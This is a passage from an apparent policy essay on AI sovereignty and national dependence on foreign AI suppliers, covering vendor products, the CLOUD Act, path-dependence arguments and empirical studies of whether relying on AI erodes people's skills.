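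Countries that share sovereignty pool their money, computing power and purchasing, on the model of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries built together. This makes it harder for a superpower to isolate any one of them, but it does not give them a superpower's resources. Chatham House notes that the EU's €20 billion programme of AI computing centres is about 5% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, and member states still depend overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models.

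A country that hedges assembles its AI from several foreign suppliers and builds its own only where independence is essential. Chatham House gives Japan as an example, which is adding domestic models to the American ones its ministries already use. Hedging takes considerable engineering skill, and buying from rival blocs may make all of them suspicious.

Hedging also works only if the suppliers are unlikely to fail together. Suppose in any year there is a 4% chance the American government orders its companies to stop serving a country, and a 1% chance that any particular company withdraws for its own reasons. With one American supplier, the country has about a 5% chance of losing its AI that year. Adding a second American supplier reduces this only to about 4%, because the government's order would stop both. If the second supplier were under a different government, with similar but independent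 risks, the chance of losing both in the same year would be about 0.25%.

### What the sovereignty products hand over

American companies have responded to the demand for independence from them by selling governments products under the name of sovereignty. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, examined the main products of this kind from five American companies. They found that the products give customers more control over some things, but more often rearrange dependence than end it.

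| Company | What the customer gets | What stays outside the customer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips in a domestic data centre, open-weight models and tools for training | New chips, which need American export approval, and software that is expensive to leave |
| Microsoft and Google | Local data storage and processing, and in some countries a cloud that a local company runs | The underlying technology, and daily operation where there is no local partner |
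| AWS | A separate European cloud with staff who live in the EU | Ownership, which AWS keeps through German subsidiaries |
| OpenAI | Local access to adapted models, sometimes from data centres in the country | The underlying models, which customers cannot inspect or modify |

Nvidia comes closest to selling ownership. By June 2026 it had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. National telecoms companies often run them, and some take as little as 90 days to set up. Kazakhstan discovered the limits of the arrangement when American export controls delayed its first supercomputer. A country that later wants to move to chips from AMD or Intel must also rewrite much of its code, which is tool lock-in on a national scale. (AMD and Intel are American too, so the move would do little for foreign-supply dependence.)

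OpenAI offers much less control and is fairly open about it. It argues that most countries cannot realistically own a frontier model and should aim for access that suits their language and needs. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such national partnerships, about half of them involving Stargate data centres. Britain was counting on one of these until OpenAI decided on its own to shelve the project.

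The cloud companies sell several degrees of separation. In the lightest, the American company still runs the cloud but gives customers some controls. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it cannot read their stored files. This protects data used with AI less well than data in an archive, because a model has to read a document to summarise it. Special hardware can shield the data while the model reads it, but the customer then has to trust the hardware.

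A stronger arrangement puts a local company in charge. In France, the defence group Thales has majority ownership of S3NS, which runs on Google's technology, and the joint venture Bleu runs on Microsoft's. The strongest protection against both inspection and sudden withdrawal is a cloud with no connection to the provider's global network. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main users of such clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that all of these systems are as isolated as their sellers suggest.

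Smaller companies rarely offer full independence either. Sovereign Australia AI depends on Nvidia chips, and most firms that build models for local languages adapt American open-weight models. When such companies call a product sovereign, they usually mean that it runs in the country and under that country's law, wherever its parts come from.

Stanford's institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and Brookings' donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Both say that donors do not influence their findings. This funding makes Stanford's criticism of the products more persuasive, but it is also a reason for some caution about their shared conclusion that countries should accept a degree of dependence on American firms.

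### Why storing data at home does not settle who can demand it

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

Suppose a French hospital keeps its records with an American provider in a data centre outside Paris. American investigators could obtain a warrant or another legal order against the provider in the United States, and the provider would have to produce the records if it controlled them. If European data protection law forbade the transfer, the provider would face two conflicting obligations, and the hospital would have little say in which one it broke. Because it needs a legal order, the American government cannot browse the hospital's files at will. But the hospital might never learn of a request, since the Act does not require providers to tell their customers, according to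 the British cloud company Civo.

In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. This account comes from Stefan Keller, an executive at the technology company Open Systems, whom the House of Lords Library quotes. Carniaux's answer confirms that keeping data in a French data centre does not guarantee its protection from such transfers, though it is not evidence that Microsoft has ever made one. Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues take such commitments as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies.

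Local ownership protects data from foreign legal orders better than local storage does. Since Thales controls S3NS, an American order to Google should not expose data that Google cannot access. AWS's European cloud offers less legal protection because AWS owns all of it. But S3NS runs on Google's technology, so it protects French data from inspection better than it protects French ministries from losing software updates.

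Governments vary in how closely they have examined this risk. In a November 2025 white paper cited by Chatham House, the Canadian government warned that another country's legal claims could put Canada's data sovereignty at risk. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the technology department had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act means for government data. He pointed to existing data protection rules, which include an assessment of American access laws for some transfers. A government that has not worked out its own exposure still falls short of informed dependence.

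### Owning the supply without being able to judge it

Owning the whole supply of AI does not ensure that officials can still judge its output. The United States owns GPS, and no foreign government could switch it off, but it still seems to have seen a need for officers who can navigate without it. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of fears of cyberattack.

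The remedies for supply dependence also assume that somebody has kept the relevant skills. Turobov's right to audit algorithms is of little use without competent auditors, and informed dependence requires staff who can evaluate a foreign model. Supporters of the position can reply that a country can train these small groups of specialists without worrying about what everyone else does. That is probably true for testing software but less convincing for policy, because the people best able to spot a bad pension forecast are usually those who work on pensions.

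Another reply is that when a country depends on a domestic AI company, its voters can at least hold that company to account through their parliament. Tanner and colleagues describe a legitimate aim of sovereignty as ensuring that unaccountable people "elsewhere" do not make the key decisions. A parliament can summon the head of a domestic company, change the law that governs it or, in the extreme, nationalise it. It has no such power over a company in California, whose own government answers to different voters.

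This is a good argument about fixing faults, but it says less about finding them. The chance that a country corrects a bad system within a year is roughly

d × r,

where d is the chance that somebody in the country notices the fault and r is the chance that the country can then force a repair or replace the system. Suppose r is 0.9 for a domestic supplier and 0.3 for a foreign one, while d is 0.8 where officials have kept their skills and 0.2 where they have not.

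| | Officials have kept their skills | Officials have lost their skills |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic supplier | 72% | 18% |
| Foreign supplier | 24% | 6% |

With these invented numbers, domestic supply triples the chance of a correction at either level of skill, so the supply view is right that ownership matters. But a country that owns its whole supply and has lost its skills does slightly worse than one that rents from abroad and has kept them. Other numbers could reverse that ranking. The formula also leaves out the sudden withdrawal of supply, which ownership protects a country against however skilled its officials are.

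Voters can raise d as well as r, but mainly for faults they feel directly. Pensioners will complain if their payments are wrong, but they are unlikely to notice that a model has been underestimating the cost of pensions in 2050. A government may also be reluctant to look for faults in a company it has chosen and funded. India's IT ministry selected Sarvam to build a national model, and South Korea's government picked five teams to do the same, so officials in both countries have some stake in the results.

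The reply also assumes that voters can remove the people in charge. Chatham House and Tanner et al. both warn that governments can use sovereign AI for surveillance and repression. Citizens of a state that did this might well be freer with a foreign assistant that their government could not alter or inspect.

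## The view that reliance is useful and reversible

A third group of writers thinks worries about reliance on AI are overstated. They expect people and governments to depend on AI much as they depend on electricity, but they think most of this dependence is worth having and people can undo most mistakes. In their view, a country is more likely to lose control of its affairs by using too little AI than by using too much.

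### When persistence is a mistake

The economic argument for this view predates AI assistants. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) argued that economists had observed that early choices persist and too readily concluded that markets trap people in bad ones. It divided path dependence into three degrees.

First-degree path dependence does no harm. A factory owner keeps a power system for decades, but she took that into account when she chose it, and no other system would have served her better. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The owner regrets it and would find it expensive to change, but she did not choose wrongly given what she knew. Only third-degree path dependence involves a mistake that somebody could have remedied, because people did not take a better option even though they could have known about it and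 the gain would have covered the cost of switching.

Liebowitz and Margolis apply a strict test, taken from the economist Oliver Williamson, to such claims. A critic has to name a feasible alternative, and anyone who wants the government to intervene has to show that the benefits exceed the costs, including the cost of running the policy. Suppose a ministry commits to an assistant that falls behind its rivals a year later. If switching would cost more than it gained, the ministry was unlucky, but by this test there is no case for a regulator to intervene.

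They think remediable mistakes are rare in markets because somebody can usually profit from correcting them. In an example they take from Arthur, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 20 once a hundred others have adopted it, while technology B starts at 4 and rises to 34. Newcomers who look only at today's value will always choose A, so everyone ends up with 20 instead of 34. A company that owned B could prevent this by paying the first user 6 to choose B and each later user slightly less. It could stop after 20 users, when B would be worth as much as an unused A, having spent 63 in total. B would eventually be worth about 1,400 more than A to its hundred users combined, and the company could hope to collect some of that in later prices. Buyers can also look ahead and choose the product they expect others to choose, and a large buyer may gain from switching alone.

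AI companies do something similar when they offer free versions of their assistants. However, the argument holds only if the owner of the better product can raise the money to subsidise it. A richer company with a worse assistant may be able to give it away for longer.

The best historical case for this view is Sony's Betamax, which Sydow and colleagues use to illustrate lock-in. Betamax lost to VHS despite a two-year head start, so its early lead was not decisive. Liebowitz and Margolis think it lost because its first tapes ran for only an hour, too short for a film or a football game. Home users moved to VHS, while broadcasters, who cared more about editing, settled on the Beta format. VHS probably also benefited from Matsushita's agreement with the electronics company RCA, which marketed a four-hour VHS machine. Still, it is hard to call buyers trapped when they abandoned the early leader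 within a few years.

### Whether the argument covers a lost skill

The argument is strongest for lock-in to a particular tool, because rival companies have an alternative to sell. It is much weaker for people's ability to work without AI, because no company earns anything by persuading, for example, an official to keep writing her own forecasts. Her ministry could pay for her to keep practising, but its current managers have little reason to do so.

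Liebowitz and Margolis's optimism has limits that apply here. They accept that "suboptimal solutions might have considerable permanence" where nobody owns the alternatives or people cannot make voluntary deals. They also point out that many social choices "may not even be recognized explicitly as choices". Most offices will probably stop doing a task by hand without recognizing that they have made a choice.

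Markets reward some skills that people use without AI. If software companies need programmers who can find faults in AI-written code, they will pay more for them, and training providers will sell courses in how to do it. The skills most at risk are those that public bodies need only occasionally and value mainly as insurance.

Even for these, remediability is a fair challenge to people who want to protect them. Suppose that keeping forecasters in practice costs a ministry £2 million a year, and that a long outage would cost £100 million more if they were out of practice. If outages were the only concern, the practice would be worth paying for only if the chance of a long one exceeded 2% a year. Practised staff also catch errors on ordinary days, which lowers the threshold. Below the threshold, the ministry is right to let the skill go. If it has good reason to think it is above the threshold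 and still does nothing, it is making the remediable kind of mistake. It could not plead ignorance later, because so many people have already published the warning.

Reversibility also depends on how many people lose the skill. In Liebowitz and Margolis's contrast between biology and economic life, extinct turtles will not reappear when shells become useful again, but drivers who gave up large engines when petrol was expensive can go back to them. A single official who has stopped forecasting can also go back, because she can relearn from a colleague. A treasury whose last forecaster has retired is somewhat closer to the case of the turtles, although it still has the textbooks and can hire from abroad.

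### Giving up a task to reach a goal

A person can lose an ability and still become more autonomous overall. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, give the example of a programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone but can produce better code with an assistant than she ever could without one. They think this may not be a problem, because people often give up independence in one task to gain more control over what they are trying to achieve.

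The same can be true of a country. A small state's trade ministry might have six lawyers and receive a 1,200-page draft agreement from a larger partner on Monday, with a reply due on Friday. Without AI, the lawyers would have to accept most of the draft. With AI, they can find the forty clauses that affect the country's fisheries and spend the week arguing about them. The lawyers may become worse at reading long agreements, but the country has gained a say in the terms.

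Buijsman and colleagues do not extend this argument to decisions and values. They divide autonomy into competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements, and authenticity, which requires that a person's values are her own. A person can accept or reject a change in her values only if she notices it. She can discover that she has lost a skill by attempting the task, but she will judge any shift in her values by the new values. The researchers therefore expect competence to be easier to restore than authenticity, sometimes just by taking the AI away. They cite no study of recovery to support this, and Margondai and colleagues would expect people beyond the surrender threshold to find recovery much harder.

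The exception may also be larger than it looks, because many technical tasks involve a choice about values. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who uses software to cut 250 applicants to five or six. She is committed to treating them fairly, but the software may reject people for reasons she would consider unfair. Pension forecasts also involve a choice about values. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a pound paid in 35 years counts for about 50p today, while at 1% it counts for about 70p. The choice of rate is partly a judgement about what today's taxpayers owe to future pensioners, so an official who leaves the rate to an assistant also delegates that judgement.

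Delegation is also safer when people can see that something has gone wrong. A broken shovel is easy to spot, and radiologists learn to recognise bad scanner images, but AI systems often fail without any obvious sign. Coding is a favourable case because a faulty program may crash or fail a test, whereas an error in a forecast for 2050 can go unnoticed for twenty years.

### Sovereignty as the power to choose

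The policy version of this view starts from a different definition of sovereignty. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) define it as "agency and choice" in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. For them, a sovereign state can make deliberate decisions about how it uses AI, whoever made the technology. They consider self-sufficiency impossible for most countries, since only 32 have data centres specialised for AI. They also argue that a state which avoids the best systems in the name of sovereignty will come to depend on states that use them.

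Song and colleagues recommend that governments decide, layer by layer, what to control directly, what to steer through regulation and purchasing, and where to depend on others. Among governments that depend on others, a "maker" negotiates a part in the work, as Brazil has done through joint research laboratories with China, while a "taker" adopts a foreign system whole and has little or no capacity to modify, audit or govern it. They warn that takers risk vendor lock-in, and they want every government to have a fallback for critical services. Their practical advice is close to the managed interdependence of Tanner and colleagues, and the two groups differ mainly in which failure they fear more.

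Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, argues in the February 2026 essay *Import Imperatives* that middle powers need frontier AI, cannot realistically build it, and should negotiate national agreements to import it. Leicht considers a mediocre national champion especially dangerous because it fails slowly. Leicht argues that ministers who have invested a few hundred million keep hearing that things are going well, so they wait another year, and then push their own officials and companies to use worse tools to protect the investment. As an illustration, Leicht jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting trying to log in to the state's video service, then phone each other instead.

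Leicht takes the risks of importing seriously but thinks that governments should match the remedy to the risk.

| What the exporter might do | Leicht's comparison | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prices or withhold the best version | A grasping software vendor | Contracts and software that let the buyer swap models |
| Ration computing power | OPEC | Providers in several countries, and some domestic data centres |
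| Cut off access | Russia | Secure domestic systems for national security, and an allied developer slightly behind the frontier |

The essay accompanied a report that Leicht co-wrote on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, so its advice also serves the exporter's interests. It also called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would badly damage the exporting country. Four months later, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models for reasons that, by Leicht's account, had little to do with its allies. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) concluded that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". A coalition of democracies could build its own frontier model, but Leicht roughly estimates that this would cost $500 billion over four years, with more than half going to about three million advanced chips and the data centres to run them. He doubts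 that governments would pay, and still considers managed dependence the likely course, though he now openly presents it as a bet.

This concedes a good deal to the supply view and also leads Leicht to dismiss cheaper insurance. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, a company a few months behind won't be able to see what to copy, and if it doesn't withhold them, other countries can buy the originals. That dismissal seems hasty for most government work. A tax office that lost its AI assistant would need a replacement that could sort letters, and a model a year behind the frontier would probably be good enough. Leicht grants that such models are useful where frontier capability does not matter. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* goes further and recommends that middle powers pool money and talent in a shared open model one or two steps behind the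 frontier, to keep the market competitive.

Middle powers could also bargain first. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that they pool the bottlenecks they already hold, such as ASML's machines and South Korean memory chips, and trade them for access. Such a coalition would face the same political difficulties as a $500 billion project but cost far less if it failed. However, guywj admits that ASML on its own has attracted more American pressure rather than deterring it.

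In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) criticises the idea that Europe should pay almost anything for access to American frontier models, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. She has a point about bargaining, because a buyer who says it cannot do without a product will not get good terms.

### What a country gives up by abstaining

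A country that avoids AI will probably have a weaker administration. Leicht expects governments to receive far more regulatory filings, legal challenges and automated messages once the people sending them have AI. If a planning office that can read 1,000 objections a year by hand received 10,000, its officials might keep all their skills and still fall so far behind that developers and courts made the decisions for them. Attackers will also have strong AI, whether stolen or openly published, so abstaining would weaken a country's defences too. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, therefore argue that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, and that they could lead in doing so.

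Reliance can produce a net gain even when skills decline. In the earlier illustration, work with AI is worth 100 a year and unaided work is worth 80, but unaided work loses 5% of its value with each year of reliance. Over ten years, a country that relies on AI gains 200 more than one that abstains. If it then loses all access, its unaided work is worth about 48 a year, which is 32 less than the other country's, and it loses a further 5 in adjusting. The outage would have to last about six years to cancel the earlier gain, and longer if officials recovered their skills with practice.

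This is a strong argument for ordinary work, but it gives every year the same weight. A treasury that lost its AI during a banking crisis might do more harm in a month than ten good years could offset. The calculation also leaves out any errors that officials failed to notice while the AI was working.

### How sovereign AI can serve censorship

National AI programmes can give a government more power over its own citizens. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, whose writers also co-wrote Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom, describes several that could do so. Thailand's laws severely restrict criticism of the monarchy, and its science agency has released a language model trained to understand Thai culture. Russia and Belarus plan to develop AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", a phrase their governments also use to justify blocking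 websites. Iran has announced a national AI platform that, according to a scientist on the project, could run even if the country were completely disconnected from the global internet.

Iran's platform shows most clearly how sovereignty can help a censor. Shutting down the internet hurts a government as well as its critics, and a domestic substitute for foreign AI would make the next shutdown less damaging. *The sovereignty trap*, an earlier essay from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, warns more generally that the language of sovereign AI can make the state the only authority that defines or denies people's rights.

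Much of this objection is a forecast. Just Security says that Thai restrictions will "likely" appear in Thai models, and it accepts that democracies have legitimate reasons to control how AI handles sensitive government data. Importing AI does not reliably avoid such restrictions, since China and Vietnam require both foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the party line on sensitive topics. The objection is therefore strongest against governments that already censor. In a democracy, it is a reason to have courts and independent auditors check a national model, and to leave citizens free to use others.

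### Where the three views part on the facts

Much of the disagreement between the three views is about facts that researchers can investigate. The case for reliance assumes that people's ability to work without AI fades slowly or returns easily, and that they leave an assistant when a better one appears, as buyers left Betamax. The erosion view assumes that AI drafts change officials' decisions without the officials noticing. The supply view depends on how willing foreign governments are to cut off access and how good the replacements would be. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on the size of that gap and the speed of progress. It also matters whether people who rely on the same few models make the same mistakes.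 If they do, a habit that is sensible for each official could still weaken the whole country's judgement.

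## Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to work and decide without it?

Using an AI assistant can make people worse at working without one, but the effect depends a good deal on how they use it. The clearest evidence of harm comes from experiments lasting a few minutes and from studies of schoolchildren. There is less evidence on experienced professionals, and the two best studies of them have conflicting results.

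People can lack a skill because they never learned it or because they lost it. A trainee whose AI assistant writes every forecast may never learn to forecast, while a veteran who does the same may slowly forget how. The erosion view predicts both. Most of the research is about learning, although the public worries mainly about forgetting.

### Three experiments that took AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems that grew harder as they went on. About half of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed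 the assistant without warning and set three more problems. (The instructions had mentioned that it would be missing for some problems, but not which.)

People who had previously had access to the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% in the control group.

The first of those gaps is probably too large. Before comparing the groups, the researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because someone who couldn't add fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept its own. This could explain the whole difference. If the excluded people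 in both groups would have solved 3% of the final problems, including them would bring both averages to about 55%. That assumption is rather harsh, since some of them may only have failed the attention check, but the possible bias makes the first experiment weak evidence on its own.

Liu and colleagues designed a second experiment to fix the problem. All 667 participants began by working alone on three easy problems. The researchers used this pretest and an attention check to exclude about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions from the pretest and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant, so that both groups had to cope with a change on the screen. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The gap was similar among people who had solved all three pretest problems, at 78% against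 85%.

The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test, and found a larger gap.

| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved without AI (AI group / control) | Problems skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
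| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The second experiment is the most reliable of the three. Its gap of six percentage points is small, roughly one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people, but the whole session lasted only about 15 minutes.

People may have scored lower without AI partly because they gave up sooner, rather than because they had lost ability. A skipped problem counted as unsolved, and in each experiment the difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving. However, the difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance (p = 0.24), so the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their unaided scores. Participants also received the same pay whether they tried or not, whereas an official whose minister is waiting for a briefing has more reason to persist.

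Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. Doing a task by hand feels slower after an assistant has done the same task in seconds, and people who seldom struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of. A simpler explanation is that the control group had more practice, because its members had worked through eleven problems by hand and seen the right answer after each mistake. If so, the AI group missed some practice but didn't lose any skill they already had.

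### Asking for answers and asking for help

In the second experiment, the harm fell mainly on the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77% for the control group. This seems to show that asking for answers, rather than hints, causes the harm.

But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and another 37 said they hadn't used it at all. Those 37 had done much the same thing as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Either they were more capable or determined to begin with, or a small group got lucky. Whichever it was, it produced a gap as large as the shortfall among people who asked for answers. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but three easy problems are a poor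 measure of determination. Liu and colleagues accept that this part of their analysis may not show cause and effect.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Their later performance was more closely linked to how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that many such findings come from studies that randomise who gets an assistant but not how people use it. This is a weakness because stronger or keener learners may simply prefer explanations.

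Using an AI assistant can also improve how well people later work without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. All the students then immediately took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored about 64%, compared with 56% for the others. A week later the gap had narrowed, with scores of 54% and 50%, but the students who had been allowed AI also wrote better essays without it. In the first session, they had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The exception was the 9% of AI users who had mainly had the assistant write for them. Their first essays got higher marks than those of students without AI, but that advantage had disappeared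 a week later.

The difference from the fraction experiments is probably due to participants' goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and that their performance would affect their pay, whereas Liu's participants gained nothing by learning. Most office work is arguably closer to the fraction experiments, because an official has to produce a briefing on time and nobody tests her on it later.

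*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm after researchers removed the assistant. Participants with less education kept a modest part of their gain, although the follow-up measured only short-run performance. So using AI briefly does not always leave people worse off. Harm seems most likely when the assistant can supply the finished answer and the user has no reason to want more than that.

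### Learning with AI over months and years

In the best-known classroom experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied roughly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on math practice problems than students without it, then 17% worse on an exam without AI. A tutoring version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss.

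Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among adult programmers learning to use an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. They gave AI help to some of the programmers, chosen at random. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the programmers with AI showed less mastery of the library in a later assessment, and how they had used the assistant again seemed to matter. Neither experiment shows people losing a skill they already had, because the students were new to the material and the programmers to the library.

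The effect may depend on seniority. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Autor and colleagues, who found that using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later work without AI, but not junior lawyers'. If the same holds in government, an assistant might improve the skills of experienced officials while doing little for the recruits who are supposed to replace them.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China for 30 months, during which the share using generative AI rose from almost none to around 80%. After six months of use, students' homework scores had risen by 18% and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores fell by 18% in the national college entrance exam and by 24% in the high-school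 entrance exam, though those losses took about two years to reach their full size. The slower decline makes sense because entrance exams cover years of material, and it suggests that short experiments might underestimate the damage.

These losses are large enough to be somewhat suspicious. Within a single subject, they are about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom quarter. The students also chose when to start using AI. The researchers compared the change in each user's scores with the change among students who never used it, and assumed that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI. That assumption fails if students start using AI because they are losing interest in school, since their marks would have fallen anyway.

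Still, the details are consistent with students letting AI do their homework. About 81% of users finished assignments in substantially less time than the fastest students without AI, and got about the marks the AI itself would be expected to get. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little, even though their earlier results had been no better. The penalty from five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, which suggests that students or their teachers were adapting.

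New recruits are the people in a ministry most like these students. The ministry uses their drafts, whereas a school has no use for the homework itself, but people learn by doing both. A manager who judges recruits only by their drafts will notice that the work has improved but not that the recruits are learning less, just as a teacher who looked only at homework would.

### Experienced doctors, with and without AI

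The most direct evidence that professionals lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had installed software to highlight suspected polyps on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

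The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The result is less certain than some later writing suggests, because the clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

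In the second period, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had managed without it a few months earlier. Yet a review of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, but Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors' own detection had declined and the software made up only part of the loss. They also suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials may have become worse at working without it.

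A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the software altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

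| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. Three of the experienced doctors found fewer polyps than before and three found more, which looks like chance. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so their differing results don't reflect a dispute between opposing groups of researchers.

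Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days and may have become less attentive in general. The Norwegian doctors had given it up, so any effect could have worn off. If that is right, the Polish doctors lost vigilance, which returns fairly quickly, rather than skill. A country could then expect its doctors to recover soon after a long outage begins, but should worry more about their work on occasional days when the system is down.

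The Norwegian trial also has limitations. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they probably never relied on it enough to lose much skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, and two years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI also did not decline, but it has the same problem, since doctors change over three years for other reasons.

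The evidence for deskilling among doctors is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. Margondai and colleagues cited colonoscopy to support their theory that competence drops sharply once reliance passes a threshold. The Norwegian results weaken the support for that theory but don't refute it, since the doctors may never have come near the threshold.

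### When people will not work without AI

A person may keep an ability but stop wanting to use it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, came across this by accident in 2025 while trying to repeat an earlier measurement with newer AI tools. It had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower in early 2025. In the repeat, developers would list tasks from their own projects, and METR would randomly decide whether they could use AI for each one.

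METR (2026) reported in February that the new results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting "more used to taking an Uber".

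This has at least two possible explanations besides dependence. One is that METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer described tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR would have paid $2,700 for the extra 18 hours of work at the old rate but $900 at the new one, and many people would put up with tedious work for the first sum but not the second.

The tools had also improved. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected AI to save them more time than before. Someone who declines to spend 20 hours on a job that takes two with AI may still be able to do it without AI. Expected time savings also explain better than a lower wage why developers held back the tasks on which AI would help most.

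METR did not test whether the developers had become worse at programming without AI, so its experience does not establish whether they refused to work without it because it was faster or because they had lost skill. The difference matters for a country's resilience because, in an emergency, developers who had refused only because AI was faster would presumably go back to working by hand, if slowly, while those who had lost the skill could not, whatever the pay.

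There is a little evidence on what happens when people agree to stop using AI. In a four-day diary study, ten knowledge workers who frequently used language models went without them. They found gaps in how they did their tasks, and felt that using AI had become a norm they could hardly escape. Working without AI also led them back to professional values they cared about. We can't infer from ten volunteers over four days how a ministry would cope, and bans and outages that affect whole populations are a better test. But the workers' mixed reaction doesn't much resemble the "preference inversion" that Margondai and colleagues describe.

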